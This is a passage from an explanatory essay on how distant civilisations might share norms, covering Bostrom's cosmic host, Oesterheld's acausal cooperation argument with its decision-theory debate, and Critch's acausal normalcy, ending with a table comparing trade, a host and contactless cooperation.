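Each of these doubts has some support. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence. He thinks dolphins don't build radio telescopes partly because they don't need any. In 2024 the philosopher Gallow modelled agents with randomly chosen desires and found weaker common tendencies than he took Bostrom to predict. The agents tended to keep their options open and avoid changes to their desires, but this is far from showing that nearly everyone would set out to settle galaxies.

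Some advanced civilisations might take no part in making norms. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2018 that a civilisation might sleep for billions of years until the universe was colder, because computing would then take less energy. It could wake up and disagree with everything the others had decided.

Bostrom's paper contains a partial answer to the critic. He claims only that there may be cosmic norms, and a god or a simulator could have power over us without expanding through space or thinking as other civilisations do. But his advice to be humble is hard to follow without knowing what the host wants. If the host's members disagree about suffering, for example, we can't work out how to treat animals by deferring to them. He suggests keeping our options open until we know more, which is sensible even if there is no host.

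A host may not be governing by agreement at all. If one party can impose its rules on the others and lose almost nothing by doing so, it is in command, even if they call the arrangement an agreement.

### Cooperation without contact

If norms had to spread by signals, each set could cover only a limited region, and Forgan's groups of civilisations might each have their own. The computer scientist Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that civilisations could cooperate without any contact. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

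Suppose that your opponent is an exact copy of you. Whatever reasoning you follow, the copy will follow it too, so you will both get 3 or both get 1. Douglas Hofstadter called it superrational to cooperate in such a case. Gloor (2017), in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, explains that players who reason in the same way and face the same problem should expect the same result, and the best result they can both have is the one where they cooperate. Oesterheld extends the argument to distant civilisations:

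1. The universe, or a multiverse, is so large that it contains many agents who reason about this kind of problem much as we do.
2. Some of them have different values from ours, and they care about what happens in places they can never reach, including here.
3. If we take their values into account in what we do here, that is evidence that agents like us elsewhere are taking our values into account.
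4. Everyone who reasons in this way can therefore expect to do better by their own values than if they all ignored one another.

We may help one civilisation and be helped by a different one. In *Invitation to comment on a draft*, Oesterheld explains that one agent may help another that can never do anything for it, because this makes it more likely that agents in a similar position will help the first agent. The agents don't need to check what the others did if they know beforehand that the others reason in a similar way.

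The similarity needn't be perfect. If your opponent in the prisoner's dilemma makes the same choice as you with probability p, you can expect 3p points if you cooperate and 5 − 4p if you defect. Cooperating is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

With many civilisations, suppose that helping costs each one c and gives the others a total benefit of b, divided equally among them. Let q be the amount by which your decision to help raises the probability that each of the others helps. Helping is then worthwhile if

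qb > c.

This has the same form as the biologists' condition for helping relatives, rb > c, but similarity in how civilisations reason takes the place of kinship. The condition doesn't depend on the number of civilisations, so a huge universe doesn't make up for a tiny q. If q is one in a million, each civilisation's help has to be worth a million times what that civilisation gives up to provide it.

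Oesterheld thinks we can find at least weak evidence about what distant agents value. He recommends encouraging ordinary cooperation, tolerance of different moral views, and moral reflection. He also wants to make sure that our descendants take part, since they should be better at working out how to help. A civilisation that cared only about its own galaxy would have no reason to join, since nobody far away could give it anything.

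### Whether a choice can count as evidence

Oesterheld's argument depends on treating our own choice as evidence of what others will do, as evidential decision theory does. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter. Defecting is then the rational choice even against a copy, because your choice doesn't affect the copy's. Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects.

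Many philosophers prefer the causal theory because an act can be a sign of a good outcome without causing it. In a standard example, smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Not smoking would be a sign that you lack the gene, but it wouldn't protect you from cancer, so it seems foolish to give up smoking for that reason. Critics of Oesterheld can similarly argue that being kind to distant aliens may be a sign that others are being kind, but doesn't cause them to be.

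His supporters can reply that the cases differ because the copy's choice follows your reasoning and the gene doesn't. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats you and the copy as carrying out the same calculation, so you in effect choose for both. Some versions of causal decision theory also recommend cooperating with a copy.

Even so, an alien civilisation that shares our logic may, unlike a copy of us, approach these problems so differently that our choice gives us almost no information about its own. The argument works best for a group of similar thinkers scattered across the universe, and nobody knows how large that group is. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists research on the subject up to 2025 in its *Overview* but doesn't currently treat the subject as a priority.

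The mathematician Andrew Critch also thinks that civilisations could influence one another without contact. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that their common norms would matter more than one-to-one "acausal trades", in which two parties who never communicate each do something for the other because they can predict each other's reasoning. One candidate norm is respect for boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell or the border of a country. A civilisation could work out that many others would favour such a rule without predicting any one of them in detail.

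One reader doubted that this shortcut would work, because a civilisation might need a perfect simulation of a partner to be sure of getting anything in return. The same reader thought people respect boundaries mainly because those on the other side can fight back. If so, the norm would give little protection to a civilisation that couldn't defend itself. Another reader of *Acausal normalcy* compared humanity to explorers entering a jungle, where the animals may have reached a balance with one another but could still eat the explorers. Critch himself says acausal norms don't solve the problem of human survival.

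A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post suggested that the group would consist of those who honestly try to find the norms and follow them, which would exclude anyone who tried to exploit the others. Locusts, the civilisations that want only to expand, would then owe the group nothing and get nothing from it.

### What each kind of agreement requires

These three routes to common rules need different conditions, and they give an early civilisation different advantages.

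| Route | What it requires | Whose goals the rules would serve | What a lead adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | Contact, and a way to check or enforce promises | Those of any party strong enough to refuse a bad deal | A better default, and so a larger share |
| A cosmic host | Powerful parties that already have norms, and newcomers able to discover them | Those of the host's members, according to how it weighs them | Possibly more votes, and a part in writing the rules |
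| Cooperation without contact | Similar reasoning, and concern for distant places | Those of everyone who reasons in a similar way | Perhaps more weight, since a larger civilisation can do more for others |

Trade rests on the fewest unusual assumptions, because people already do it and it works under any common theory of rational choice. But it is possible only between civilisations that can exchange messages. Cooperation without contact could work at any distance, but it fails if causal decision theory is right or if alien reasoning has too little in common with ours. A host made up of distant civilisations would depend on the same kind of reasoning to influence us, while a simulator would not.

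Civilisations would probably find it easiest to accept a very limited rule, under which nobody attacks or makes threats and everyone keeps what they hold. A war that destroys galaxies would set back almost any goal, so the pi civilisation and its neighbour could both sign such a treaty without agreeing about anything else. The treaty would leave each free to pursue its own goals at home, but it would also make the borders at the time of signing permanent, and the civilisation that started first would usually have the most territory.
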